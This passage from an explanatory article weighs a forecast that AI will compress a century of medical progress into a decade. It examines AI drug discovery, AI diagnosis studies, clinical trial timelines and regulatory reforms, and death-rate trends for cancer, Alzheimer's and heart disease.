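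Even the Phase 1 figure probably overstates AI's advantage. Many of the 75 molecules aim at well-known targets or are older compounds with a new purpose, so researchers had reason to expect them to be safe. A drug also counts as a success when its owner decides to continue testing it. A start-up with one or two products has a strong incentive to continue, while a large company with dozens may drop a safe drug because another looks more profitable. Companies also apply the AI label inconsistently. One that needs investors will advertise its use of AI, while a large drug maker may use similar software without saying so, and its drugs then count toward the figure for all drugs.

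Some of these biases may make AI look less effective than it is. Young companies often take on harder diseases, and most of the molecules came from software that is several years old and predates today's language models. Nobody can yet know the success rate of drugs designed in 2026, because hardly any can have finished even Phase 1.

### Better diagnosis

AI's most impressive medical scores are in diagnosis. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system it presented in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). MAI-DxO makes a language model play a panel of doctors who suggest possible diseases, argue about them and choose the next question or test. Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that the best results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and that much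 of the improvement came from better underlying models rather than from the panel.

The study tested doctors and AI on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They began each case with a short description of the patient. A separate AI held the full file and revealed findings only when asked, and each test added to an estimated bill. MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83 per cent of cases. Physicians did so in 36 per cent with textbooks and online references and 22 per cent without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On a set of more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 and 47 per cent. A cheaper version diagnosed 81 per cent of the difficult cases correctly.

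The test understated doctors' ability because the participants were generalists working alone, while hospitals usually send such puzzling cases to specialists or a team. The journal had already published the hard cases, so some may have been in the models' training data. Every patient in the set was seriously ill, so the AI had little chance of wrongly diagnosing a healthy person with a rare disease. EconoTimes stresses that the study did not measure effects on patients' health. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston but has not said when it will start.

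A separate study tested an older OpenAI model on emergency room cases and found a smaller lead over physicians. The model was right or nearly right in 67 per cent of cases and physicians in 55 per cent, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The model worked from text alone, while a doctor can also see how ill someone looks. David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, who was not involved in the study, told Michigan Public that such a system was possibly ready for use (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026). He said the open question was how to introduce it in ways that "actually improve care".

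Better diagnosis could prevent a lot of harm. David Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated in 2023 that misdiagnosis kills or permanently disables about 795,000 Americans a year, though other researchers think the number is too high. Nearly 40 per cent of that harm came from five conditions, including stroke, sepsis and lung cancer. These are common illnesses that doctors miss or recognise too late, so a system's performance on rare, puzzling cases may be a poor measure of how much of this harm it could prevent.

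Better diagnosis could also arrive sooner than new drugs, since a hospital can install software in months. But it helps patients benefit from treatments that already exist, and the possible gain is limited. Going from 36 per cent to a perfect score would be a less than threefold improvement, and it could happen only once. If no treatment can stop a disease, a correct diagnosis may spare the patient useless tests and months of worry, but it can't cure them. Better diagnosis is therefore a reasonable part of the broad progress in the Nasdaq forecast, but it does little to support the video's claim about four diseases.

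AI may help indirectly by finding patients for trials while treatment can still benefit them. In a Danish study, people with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis waited a median of about two years from first symptoms to diagnosis.

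## How long trials and approval take

A new drug usually takes eight to ten years to go from its first test in a person to approval, and about 14 out of 15 fail on the way. Much of that time is spent finding patients, signing contracts and waiting for decisions, all of which could go faster. The rest is spent waiting to see what the drug does in the body, which is much harder for AI or anyone else to speed up.

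### From a promising molecule to an approved drug

Before anyone takes a new drug, researchers test it in animals for harmful effects and work out how to make it to a consistent standard. This work and the discovery work before it take much longer at some companies than at others. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* reports a median of 5.1 years from first financing to first human trial across nine companies. In the United States, the company then applies to the FDA and can start the trial if the agency doesn't object within 30 days.

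Phase 1, the safety test, usually involves a few dozen people. Phase 2, the first serious test of benefit, often involves one or two hundred patients, and Phase 3 hundreds or thousands. Regulators then check the results, inspect the factories and decide. The lengths in the table are averages for 2011 to 2020 from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, and the success rates, for 2014 to 2023, come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*

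| Stage | Average length | Share that succeed | Drugs left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 47% | 47 |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 28% | 13 |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 55% | 7.2 |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | 92% | 6.7 |
| **Total** | **10.5 years** | **6.7%** | |

Other estimates of the total are mostly lower. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) examined 405 drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020 and found a median of 8.3 years from first human test to approval. *Breast cancer drugs* found a median of 7.8 years for breast cancer and 6.9 for other cancers. *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), by an executive at IQVIA, which runs trials for drug makers, gives the latest figures, 8.9 years for 2024 and 10 for 2025. The increase is weak evidence about AI's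 effect, because a drug approved in 2025 after ten years entered trials around 2015.

A social media post in November 2026 gave a median time of 10 years and a mean of 14 for the 20 drugs most recently approved in the United States. The median is plausible, since IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) gives the same median for 2025. The mean is well above the published figures, though a sample of 20 could produce it. If 16 drugs took 10 years and four took 30, the median would be 10 and the mean 14. The mean would then be a poor guide to how long a new drug is likely to take, because a few very slow drugs would have raised it.

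### Waiting for biology and waiting for people

Some of the waiting in Phase 1 is unavoidable because doctors give the first volunteers a low dose and watch for harm before giving the next group more. If side effects take a month to appear, five dose levels take at least five months. FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) reports that Phase 1 trials can take up to two years in the United States and nine months in China. It attributes the delays to ethics reviews, hospital contracts, enrolment and trial site preparation. The comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets a slow American trial against an ordinary Chinese one. But volunteers' bodies work the same way in both countries, so most of the difference must come from organisation and rules.

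Recruitment is probably the largest delay that people could shorten. It took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, according to Applied Clinical Trials. Poor recruitment is also a common reason for trials to fail. Of the 28,561 stopped trials in *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*, 37 per cent had too few participants, more than three times the share that stopped because of disappointing results or safety problems.

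Even with enough volunteers, researchers may have to wait for people to fall ill. In Clinical Trials Abundance's *The clinical trial bottlenecks game*, players try to speed up a simplified version of a real trial of a vaccine against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer. The vaccine was 98 per cent effective, yet the trial in the game takes about two years. Recruiting 12,000 women, at 8 per cent of that total a month, takes just over a year. Most of the remaining time is spent waiting for unvaccinated women to catch the virus and develop serious changes in their cervical cells. In the real trial's main analysis, 42 women on placebo and one on the vaccine developed such changes.

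If *n* people take a placebo and each has a yearly risk *r* of the outcome, then after *t* years

number of cases ≈ *n* × *r* × *t*

Researchers can halve the wait by enrolling twice as many people, but then they have to find them.

Manufacturing adds delays of both kinds. Regulators usually want a year of data showing that the medicine does not degrade in storage, and the only sure way to get that data is to store the medicine for a year. Companies can do this during the trials if they are willing to pay before they know whether the drug works. Many wait, and they also pause between trials to analyse results, raise money and decide what to do next. These pauses grew by three months in 2025, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

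The FDA's review is mostly administrative. Its usual target is ten months, or six for priority drugs, but Brown and colleagues found that it approved the COVID-19 drug remdesivir in 76 days. A rejection delays a drug much more than a slow review does, since drugs that needed more than one attempt at approval took 1.8 years longer overall.

### A drug candidate found in January 2027

If AI finds a drug candidate in January 2027 that eventually succeeds, the drug will need perhaps a year and a half of animal tests and manufacturing work before human trials can start. Trials and approval will then take the average times given above.

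Nobody has measured how much of each stage is administrative, so that column in the table below is an estimate. The preparation figure starts from the FDA's (2026) view that companies could save 6 to 12 months by collecting only the manufacturing data that Phase 1 requires. The Phase 1 figure is based on the comparison with China. The figures for Phases 2 and 3 each include 16 months of recruitment and eight months of contracts, preparation and gaps. Counting recruitment as administrative is generous, because with a rare disease there may be too few patients.

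| Stage | Years at today's pace | Administrative part | Years with that part halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation for human trials | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| **Total** | **12.0** | **7.0** | **8.5** |
| **Approval** | **January 2039** | | **Mid-2035** |

At today's pace the drug would arrive two years after the end of 2036, but if every administrative delay were halved, it would arrive about 18 months before that date.

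Approval on a surrogate endpoint would also be barely fast enough. The FDA can grant accelerated approval on such evidence to drugs for serious diseases, and Brown and colleagues found that this was associated with three years' less development time. With that reduction, the candidate would reach patients in January 2036. But the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 4.5 years, and at the low end the drug would arrive in mid-2037.

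The result for today's pace also depends on the figures used. With the 8.3-year median from Brown and colleagues, approval would come in October 2036, just in time. A fairly quick drug from early 2027 could therefore meet the deadline without any reform, but one from 2028 would have to be much faster than the median.

Researchers would have little chance to learn from failure. Even with the administrative delays halved, Phase 2 results would not arrive until about May 2032, and a new drug based on them would reach patients in late 2040. With an 8.5-year delay, discovery would also have to go about 61 times as fast as before to fit a century of progress into the decade, by the same arithmetic that gave 11 times for Amodei's one-year delay. Even approved treatments can take years to reach patients. Eight years after the one-pill cure for hepatitis C, most people with the virus still did not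 know they had it.

Surrogate endpoints can speed up approval, but they can also lead the FDA to approve drugs that don't work. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, because fewer women who took it gave birth before 37 weeks. A larger trial later found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

### What made the fastest cases fast

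Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine went from its first volunteer to emergency authorisation in under eight months. The companies overlapped the trial phases instead of running them one after another, and could draw on years of research into related coronaviruses. The virus was also spreading rapidly, so cases accumulated quickly. By mid-November 2020, 170 of the main trial's roughly 43,000 volunteers had fallen ill with COVID-19, 162 of them on placebo, while the HPV trial took years to collect 43 cases. The FDA wanted at least six months of safety data for full approval.

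Drugs with large effects can also move quickly without a pandemic. Osimertinib, a lung cancer drug, went from its first human test to accelerated approval in about two years and eight months. It targets tumours with a particular mutation, so doctors could choose the patients most likely to benefit. Tumours shrank in about 59 per cent of those patients, and the company did not have to wait to see whether they lived longer.

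Elexacaftor, part of a three-drug pill for cystic fibrosis, took two years and ten months and did not need accelerated approval. The pill improved patients' breathing within four weeks, which is easy to measure and important to them. Its maker, Vertex, had already developed three drugs for the disease, each of which took more than five years. Brown and colleagues attribute some of the speed to that experience and to greater certainty about what regulators wanted. Even if AI made every drug excellent, companies would not immediately know every disease as well as Vertex knew cystic fibrosis.

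The fastest case involved a single patient. KJ Muldoon was born in Philadelphia in 2024 with a genetic fault that let toxic ammonia build up in his blood. Doctors designed a gene-editing treatment for his mutation and gave him the first dose in February 2025, about six months after he was born. The FDA took a week to allow the treatment. KJ could then eat more protein and needed less medication, but his doctors did not say he was cured.

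Doctors could move this fast because they knew which letter of his DNA was wrong, could reach the liver with an existing delivery method, and had no other effective treatment except a liver transplant. They also didn't have to show that the treatment would work in anyone else. In February 2026 the FDA proposed a more regular route for such therapies, described in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026). This could help many people with inherited diseases, one small group at a time, but most common diseases don't have a single faulty gene to correct.

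### Changes to the rules in 2025 and 2026

The United States has changed its approval process more than Europe has. In June 2025, the FDA announced vouchers that would cut review to one or two months for selected drugs. Based on the table above, that would save a little over a year. A bigger change in principle came in February 2026, when two senior FDA officials announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that the agency would normally ask for one main trial plus supporting evidence, instead of two main trials. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) reports that the FDA adopted the policy in draft guidance in June.

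Requiring one trial instead of two will probably save more money than time, because companies often run the two trials side by side. The law has allowed approval on one trial since 1997, and cancer drugs often take that route. Under the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to work in one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in two, so relying on one trial is riskier and makes the supporting evidence more important. BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* notes that the FDA may still want two trials when a drug's benefit shows only in a surrogate endpoint. Companies may therefore be unable to combine a single trial with a surrogate endpoint.

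Operation TrialBlazer, a US government programme from June 2026, deals more directly with administrative delays. In September, the FDA (2026) opened one part of the programme to applicants. Companies in this part prepare their first human trials with research institutions, and the agency reviews each part of the application as it arrives. In *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays*, Francisco Beca told Bilodeau (2026) that faster regulation does not necessarily bring scientific success, and that companies often design trials badly. Beca is chief medical officer of QuantHealth, which sells AI for trials.

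The most ambitious American plan is Surpass, a five-year programme that the government announced on 30 September. Officials want to replace a sequence of separate trials with continuous learning, according to Jensen (2026) in *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials*. A trial of drugs for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, suggests how much time that could save. It tests several drugs within one permanent organisation and combines Phases 2 and 3. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* puts the time at 37 months per drug, compared with 6.7 years for separate phases. With that time saved, the candidate from January 2027 would reach approval in the first half of 2035 without any other reform. But the first four drugs in the ALS trial all missed their main goal, so the design mostly helped researchers find that out sooner.

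European reforms mainly concern permission to start trials. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act, which would cut the maximum time for authorising a multinational trial from 106 days to 75, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU Biotech Act*. Even saving those 31 days before each of three trials would bring a drug to patients only about three months sooner. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European Biotech Directive* reports that the Act was still under negotiation in mid-2026. A voluntary pilot that began in January 2026 aims for 70 days, according to Jones Day's *The Proposed European Biotech Act* (2026).

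### How far AI can speed up the trials

Amodei said at Nasdaq that AI could speed up trials substantially. The EU's health commissioner, Olivér Várhelyi, goes further and hopes AI can cut development times and costs by around 80 to 90 per cent, according to Science|Business' *First part of the long-awaited Biotech Act*. The evidence so far supports much smaller savings.

The evidence that AI can speed up trials is strongest for finding patients. In 2025 Ozan Unlu and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, reported a randomised test with 4,476 people who might have qualified for a heart failure trial. A language model searched the medical records of half of them, and staff searched the rest by hand. With AI, 35 people joined the trial, compared with 19 without it. If every Phase 2 and 3 trial filled that much faster, the candidate from January 2027 would finish its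 twelve-year path about 15 months sooner, or 1.1 times as fast. Hospitals competing for the same few patients would gain less.

Simulated control groups can reduce the number of patients a trial needs. A model trained on earlier patients predicts how each volunteer would have fared on placebo, and researchers compare the prediction with what happened. If the correlation between predictions and real outcomes is ρ, then

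patients needed = (1 − ρ²) × the usual number

A correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces the number of patients needed by a quarter, which shortens a 16-month recruitment by about four months. The European Medicines Agency accepted a method of this kind in 2022, but that method still uses a real placebo group. Replacing the placebo group would reduce the number of patients further, but it would be riskier because a model trained on past patients may not reflect improvements in ordinary care, which would make a new drug look better than it is. Neither approach shortens the time it takes to get results from the patients who take the drug.

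AI might also help by sending better candidates into trials. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75 per cent of AI-enabled drugs from small companies passed Phase 1 in the latest three-year period, well above the rate for similar companies' other drugs. The AI-enabled drugs did no better than the others in Phase 2, however, and the sample was small. Software that forecasts trial results could in principle help companies avoid some failed trials. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a model that, given one drug that won approval and one that did not, would pick the approved one about 80 per cent of the time. But its most useful inputs included the results of earlier trials, which do not exist for a new molecule.

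Amodei's best argument is that AI could find drugs with much larger effects. A reader commenting at Asimov Press argues that if every patient with a chronic disease were perfectly healthy a few months after taking a new drug, nobody would need 15 years of studies. That is probably right about whether the drug works, but safety is harder to establish quickly, because a large benefit does not make rare or delayed harm appear any sooner. A side effect seen in none of 300 patients could still affect one in 100. For long-term medicines against diseases that are not life-threatening, international guidelines call for about 1,500 people to have taken the drug before approval, at least 100 of them for a year. Regulators accept less for a fatal disease. For an ordinary daily pill, that year of treatment alone would take all the time Amodei allows from start to finish.

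## What the forecast would mean for cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness

Americans gained about 19 years of life expectancy in the century to 2024, so Amodei's forecast could mean that they gain another 19 in a decade. Other equally defensible readings range from about five extra years to about 70. The choice of measure matters even more for the four diseases he named in the roadshow video. For Alzheimer's, multiplying past trends by ten gives anything from the near disappearance of deaths to a fivefold rise.

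### What a century of progress amounts to

Life expectancy is the average number of years a newborn would live if death rates stayed as they are. In the United States it rose from just under 60 in 1924 to 79.0 in 2024, according to *Mortality in the United States, 2024* (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, 2026). The 2024 figure was a record (CDC, *U.S. Life Expectancy Hits Record High as Drug Overdose Deaths Decline*, 2026). PRB (2002), a population research organisation, puts the larger gain between 1900 and 2000 at 29 years for women and 26 for men, mostly because fewer infants and children died of infections.

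New drugs had little to do with the early part of that gain. CDC's *Historical Leading Causes of Death* lists influenza and pneumonia, tuberculosis, and diarrhoeal disease as the leading causes of death in 1900. According to *Death Rates by Cause of Death, 1900–2001*, tuberculosis killed 194 of every 100,000 Americans in 1900 and 46 in 1940, a fall of 76 per cent before anyone had discovered an antibiotic that worked against it. Deaths from influenza and pneumonia halved by 1930, also before antibiotics. Vaccines then nearly eliminated diphtheria, one of the ten leading causes of death in 1900, and antibiotics prevented most of the remaining deaths from tuberculosis.

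Economists still disagree about how much clean water contributed. *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts* (Anderson, Charles and Rees, 2022) linked water filtration to an 11 to 12 per cent fall in infant deaths and found no benefit from the other sanitation measures it studied. Cutler and Miller (2022) replied under the same title. After correcting errors in their earlier data, they still credited filtration with 38 per cent of the fall in total deaths in their sample of cities.

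Medicines matter more now. American life expectancy rose by 3.3 years between 1990 and 2015. Buxbaum, Chernew and colleagues (2020), in *Contributions Of Public Health, Pharmaceuticals, And Other Medical Care*, attributed 44 per cent of the gain to public health and 35 per cent to drugs. Drugs therefore added a little over one year in that 25-year period, a rate of nearly five years per century.

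Amodei used a much more ambitious measure in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wrote that life expectancy had almost doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75, so doubling it again to 150 would be "on trend". The table shows the 2024 figure plus a century's gain, with the gain measured in six ways.

| Basis | Gain in a century (years) | US life expectancy after that gain |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines alone, at the 1990–2015 pace | 5 | 84 |
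| Everything, at the 2000–2024 pace | 9 | 88 |
| Everything, at the 1990–2015 pace | 13 | 92 |
| The actual gain, 1924–2024 | 19 | 98 |
| The actual gain, 1900–2000 | 28 | 107 |
| Amodei's second doubling | 71 | 150 |

The gains have shrunk partly because the people left to save are older. A child who survives diphtheria may gain 70 years, while a 75-year-old who survives cancer may gain ten. Kenworthy cites an official estimate that eliminating cancer as a cause of death would add only three years to American life expectancy. Ending heart disease would probably add somewhat more. Even if the prediction in the video came entirely true, life expectancy would still fall well short of 98, so by this measure alone, ending all four groups of diseases would not match the last century's progress.

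Raw death rates are an even worse measure of progress against cancer. Despite a century of such progress, cancer killed about 200 of every 100,000 Americans in 2000, up from 64 in 1900, largely because far more people lived long enough to get it.

### Multiplying the trends by ten

Age-adjusted death rates avoid this problem because they show what would have happened if the population's age mix had stayed the same. CDC's *Age-adjusted death rates for selected causes of death* has them from 1950. Suppose a rate went from *R*₀ to *R*₁ over *n* years. If it kept changing by the same percentage each year for another century, it would end at

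*R*₁ × (*R*₁ / *R*₀)^(100/*n*)

At ten times the pace, the death rate from heart disease would fall as far in ten years as it otherwise would in a century. The calculation has to use percentage declines, because the rate has fallen by an average of 5.8 deaths per 100,000 people a year since 1950, and ten times that would take it below zero within three years.

The table applies the formula to three past periods, using the 2024 rates from Xu and colleagues as the starting point for the decade to 2036. All figures are deaths per 100,000 people. Suicide is included as a proxy for mental illness, though a poor one.

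| Cause of death | Rate in 2024 | 2036, using the trend since 1950 | 2036, using the trend since 2000 | 2036, using the trend since 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 157.6 | 27 | 20 | 85 |
| Cancer | 139.4 | 89 | 31 | 45 |
| Alzheimer's | 27.1 | no data | 146 | 4 |
| Suicide | 13.7 | 14 | 43 | 8 |

Even the most favourable trends would leave about a fifth of today's death rate from cancer and an eighth of the rate from heart disease. The tenfold speed-up of past progress that Amodei forecast at Nasdaq would therefore not make either disease a thing of the past. That would take a much larger speed-up or a different kind of progress. Falling death rates also don't guarantee fewer deaths. The overall US death rate in 2025 was the lowest ever recorded, according to *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026). Yet more people died of heart disease and cancer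 than in 2024, mainly because there were more old people.

### Cancer

Cancers differ by the organ they start in, the mutations that drive them and how easily the immune system can detect them. Two people with lung cancer may need different drugs. The cells within a single tumour differ too, so a drug can kill nearly all of them and leave a few resistant ones that regrow the tumour. Thyroid and pancreatic cancer are unlikely to share a cure. *Cancer Statistics 2026* (Siegel et al., 2026) reports that 98 per cent of Americans with thyroid cancer survive for five years, after allowing for other causes of death, compared with 13 per cent of those with pancreatic cancer.

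Doctors can already cure, control or prevent some cancers. In one trial, 97 people with advanced myeloma, a bone marrow cancer, received a single infusion of the CAR-T treatment cilta-cel. About a third were alive five years later with no disease progression and no further treatment. Daily pills can control chronic myeloid leukaemia. Most patients who take them now have a near-normal life expectancy, and five-year survival for the disease has risen from 22 to 70 per cent since the mid-1970s. Rebecca Siegel, quoted in the American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026), credits research with "turning many cancers from a death sentence into a chronic disease". Vaccination against HPV can prevent almost all cervical cancer.

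The American cancer death rate fell by 34 per cent between 1991 and 2023 as people smoked less, doctors found tumours earlier and treatment improved. Siegel et al. estimate that this meant 4.8 million fewer deaths. Five-year survival for all cancers combined rose from 49 per cent in the mid-1970s to 63 per cent in the mid-1990s and 70 per cent for people diagnosed between 2015 and 2021. For cancers that had already spread to distant organs, five-year survival rose from 17 to 35 per cent after the mid-1990s.

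The best recent cancer drugs work very well in small groups of patients. Dostarlimab, an antibody that helps immune cells attack tumours, made rectal tumours disappear in all 49 patients who completed treatment in a trial published in 2025, so none of them needed immediate surgery. But their tumours all lacked a particular DNA repair system, as only 5 to 10 per cent of rectal cancers do. Lorlatinib, a pill for the one in about 25 lung cancers driven by a fault in the ALK gene, kept 60 per cent of patients alive for five years without their cancer progressing, compared with 8 per cent on an older drug. Researchers would need dozens more successes like these to cover most patients, and they don't know whether common tumours that have already spread have any weakness that drugs could target without the cancer evolving resistance.

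The cancer death rate has fallen by 1.5 per cent a year since 2001, and a century at that pace would cut it by 78 per cent. Amodei's essay suggested that reductions of 95 per cent or more in both deaths and new cases were possible. It put the annual fall in the death rate at about 2 per cent, but even that would cut the rate by only 87 per cent over a century. The rate of new cases rose by 0.2 per cent a year from 2012 to 2022, and a century at that pace would leave it 22 per cent higher. Progress looks faster when measured by survival, which rose by about seven percentage points in 22 years and would pass 100 per cent within a century at that pace.

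Siegel et al. consider death rates a better guide to progress than survival rates, because earlier diagnosis can lengthen measured survival without postponing death. Pancreatic cancer survival rose from 4 to 13 per cent partly because scans now find more of a slow-growing type. Survival for the most common type is still 8 per cent.

The 78 per cent figure may be too optimistic because part of the past decline came from people giving up smoking. Only 11 per cent of American adults still smoke, so quitting will contribute less in future. The tenfold pace would also require the cancer death rate to fall by 14 per cent a year for ten years, more than twice as fast as deaths from melanoma, a skin cancer, fell in their best years. Melanoma deaths fell by almost 6 per cent a year between 2013 and 2017, after drugs that release the immune system's brakes transformed treatment, but the decline then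 slowed to 1.2 per cent a year. Lung cancer deaths fell by about 4 per cent a year in the decade to 2023.

The figure may also be too pessimistic, because the drugs behind the recent gains are new and doctors have only begun to combine them or use them before cancer spreads. If AI made it routine to find the right drug for each tumour, many small groups of patients could benefit at once. Even then, confirming a cure would take time, and patients treated after November 2031 would not reach the five-year mark before the video's deadline.

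### Alzheimer's disease

Alzheimer's is the most common cause of dementia. A protein fragment called amyloid builds up between brain cells, tangles of another protein, tau, form inside them, and the cells gradually die. Amyloid starts to accumulate 15 to 20 years before memory fails. By the time most patients see a doctor, they have lost brain cells that no known treatment can replace. A cure in the ordinary sense would have to restore memory and independence. Control would mean stopping the decline early, and prevention would mean stopping the disease before symptoms begin. In his earlier essay, Amodei aimed for prevention and conceded that existing damage might be very difficult to reverse. For people who are already ill, the video's "relics of the past" went further than that.

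In 2023 lecanemab, an antibody that helps to clear amyloid, became the first drug to win full FDA approval for slowing Alzheimer's. The approval rested on a trial of 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's, in which doctors rated memory and daily functioning on an 18-point scale where higher scores are worse. After 18 months, patients on lecanemab had worsened by 1.21 points and those on placebo by 1.66. That is 27 per cent less decline, or a delay of about five months. Scans found brain swelling in about 13 per cent of those on the drug, usually without symptoms.

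Critics doubt that patients would notice a difference of 0.45 points, since studies of the scale suggest that about one point is the smallest change that matters to a person with early symptoms. Supporters reply that the gap could widen with longer treatment. A second antibody, donanemab, slowed decline by 35 per cent on a different scale in people with less tau in their brains, but by only 22 per cent across all 1,736 participants. That fits the idea that these drugs work better when treatment starts earlier.

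To treat people before they have symptoms, researchers first have to find healthy people with amyloid, which has become easier since the FDA cleared a blood test in 2025 to help diagnose people with symptoms. They then have to give many of these people a drug that can cause brain swelling, even though some would never have developed dementia. Trials also take years. The A4 trial gave another antibody, solanezumab, to people with amyloid but no symptoms, followed them for four and a half years, and found in 2023 that the drug did not slow their decline. Solanezumab doesn't clear existing plaques, so its failure is weak evidence about whether newer antibodies would work. AHEAD 3-45, which began in 2020, gives lecanemab or a placebo to similar people for four years.

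Some encouraging evidence comes from families with rare mutations that cause Alzheimer's at a predictable and often early age. In results published in 2025, 22 people without symptoms had taken an amyloid-clearing antibody for an average of eight years, and their risk of developing symptoms appeared to have halved. But those years had no placebo group, and the disease may behave differently in older people without such a mutation. The main unknown is how much amyloid still drives the disease once doctors can detect it. If tau or inflammation is driving the disease by then, clearing amyloid will at most slow it.

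The death rates in the table are almost useless for Alzheimer's. The recorded rate rose from 18.1 per 100,000 in 2000 to 31.0 in 2017, largely because doctors became more willing to write the disease on death certificates. It then fell to 27.1 in 2024, probably partly because COVID-19 had killed many people with dementia who would otherwise have died of Alzheimer's a little later. The multiplied trend gives a rate of 146 or 4, depending on the starting year, and neither figure reflects any change in treatment.

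New cases of dementia are a better measure. In 2020 Frank Wolters and colleagues combined studies of nearly 50,000 people in Europe and North America and found that the risk of dementia at a given age had fallen by about 13 per cent per decade since 1988. A century at that pace would cut the risk by 75 per cent. Better education and treatment of blood pressure may explain much of the fall, though nobody is sure. Faster drug discovery would not speed up those causes, so 75 per cent could easily be too high. But none of the fall came from drugs aimed at the disease itself, and an effective preventive drug would add to it, so the figure could also be too low.

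### Heart disease

Most deaths from heart disease are due to ischaemic heart disease, in which cholesterol-filled deposits build up in the arteries that feed the heart. If a deposit bursts, a clot can block the artery and kill part of the heart muscle. Heart failure, faulty valves and disturbed rhythms also count as heart disease, and they often need different treatments.

Medicine has made more progress against heart disease than against any other disease on Amodei's list. Its death rate in the United States fell from 588.8 per 100,000 in 1950 to 157.6 in 2024, a drop of 73 per cent. Earl Ford and colleagues estimated that treatments accounted for about 47 per cent of the fall in coronary deaths between 1980 and 2000, and changes such as less smoking and lower cholesterol for 44 per cent. Buxbaum and colleagues found that the decline in deaths from ischaemic heart disease contributed more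 to the rise in life expectancy after 1990 than progress against any other condition.

Progress has slowed since then. *Trends in Mortality Associated With Ischemic Heart Disease and Screenable Cancers* reports that deaths from ischaemic heart disease among men fell by 4.4 per cent a year from 1999 to 2011, but by only about 2 per cent a year from 2012 to 2024. Rising obesity and diabetes probably explain part of the slowdown. People who survive heart attacks also live long enough to develop heart failure. Deaths from heart failure and rhythm disorders have risen since 1970, while deaths from heart attacks have fallen sharply.

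The newest cholesterol drugs came from a genetic discovery. In 2006 Jonathan Cohen and colleagues reported that some people carry a broken copy of a gene called PCSK9, which normally reduces the liver's ability to remove LDL, the harmful form of cholesterol, from the blood. Among Black Americans in their study, carriers had 28 per cent less LDL than non-carriers and 88 per cent less coronary heart disease. Evolocumab, an antibody that blocks the PCSK9 protein, lowers LDL by more than half. In a trial published in 2025, 12,257 high-risk patients who had never had a heart attack or stroke took it or a placebo for about four and a half years. Heart attack, stroke or death from coronary disease occurred in 6.2 per cent of patients on evolocumab and 8.0 per cent of those on placebo, a reduction in risk of about a quarter.

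A modest reduction in LDL from birth gave far more protection than a large one in later life, presumably because deposits never had time to build up in the arteries. Many patients stop taking cholesterol pills, so treatments that last for months or years could help. Inclisiran, which stops liver cells from making PCSK9, halves LDL with two injections a year. Gene editing might need only one treatment. In 2025 Verve Therapeutics reported a trial in which 14 people received a single infusion to switch off the PCSK9 gene in their livers. LDL fell by 53 per cent on average in the handful who received the highest dose. Researchers will need many years to learn whether a permanent change is safe enough for healthy young adults.

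The full benefit would take even longer to arrive, because a 30-year-old treated in 2032 would probably not have had a heart attack until the 2060s anyway. Older people could see a smaller benefit within a few years. Lower cholesterol would not repair a heart that is already damaged, because adults replace less than 1 per cent of their heart muscle cells a year for most of their lives. Nobody knows how to make those cells regenerate safely, and unless someone finds out, heart failure will probably remain a problem for longer than heart attacks.

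A century of progress at the average pace since 1950, compressed into a decade, would cut the death rate from heart disease by 83 per cent by 2036. At the pace since 2018, the cut would be 46 per cent. The larger figure may be unrealistic because doctors have already made many of the easiest gains, and some, such as getting a patient to give up smoking, can't be repeated. The smaller figure may be too pessimistic because it reflects a period of rising obesity, which drugs can now treat. In a trial with 17,604 overweight or obese people who had cardiovascular disease but not diabetes, semaglutide, the active ingredient in Ozempic, reduced heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 20 per cent. Much of the remaining gain would come from getting existing drugs to the people who need them.

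### Mental illness

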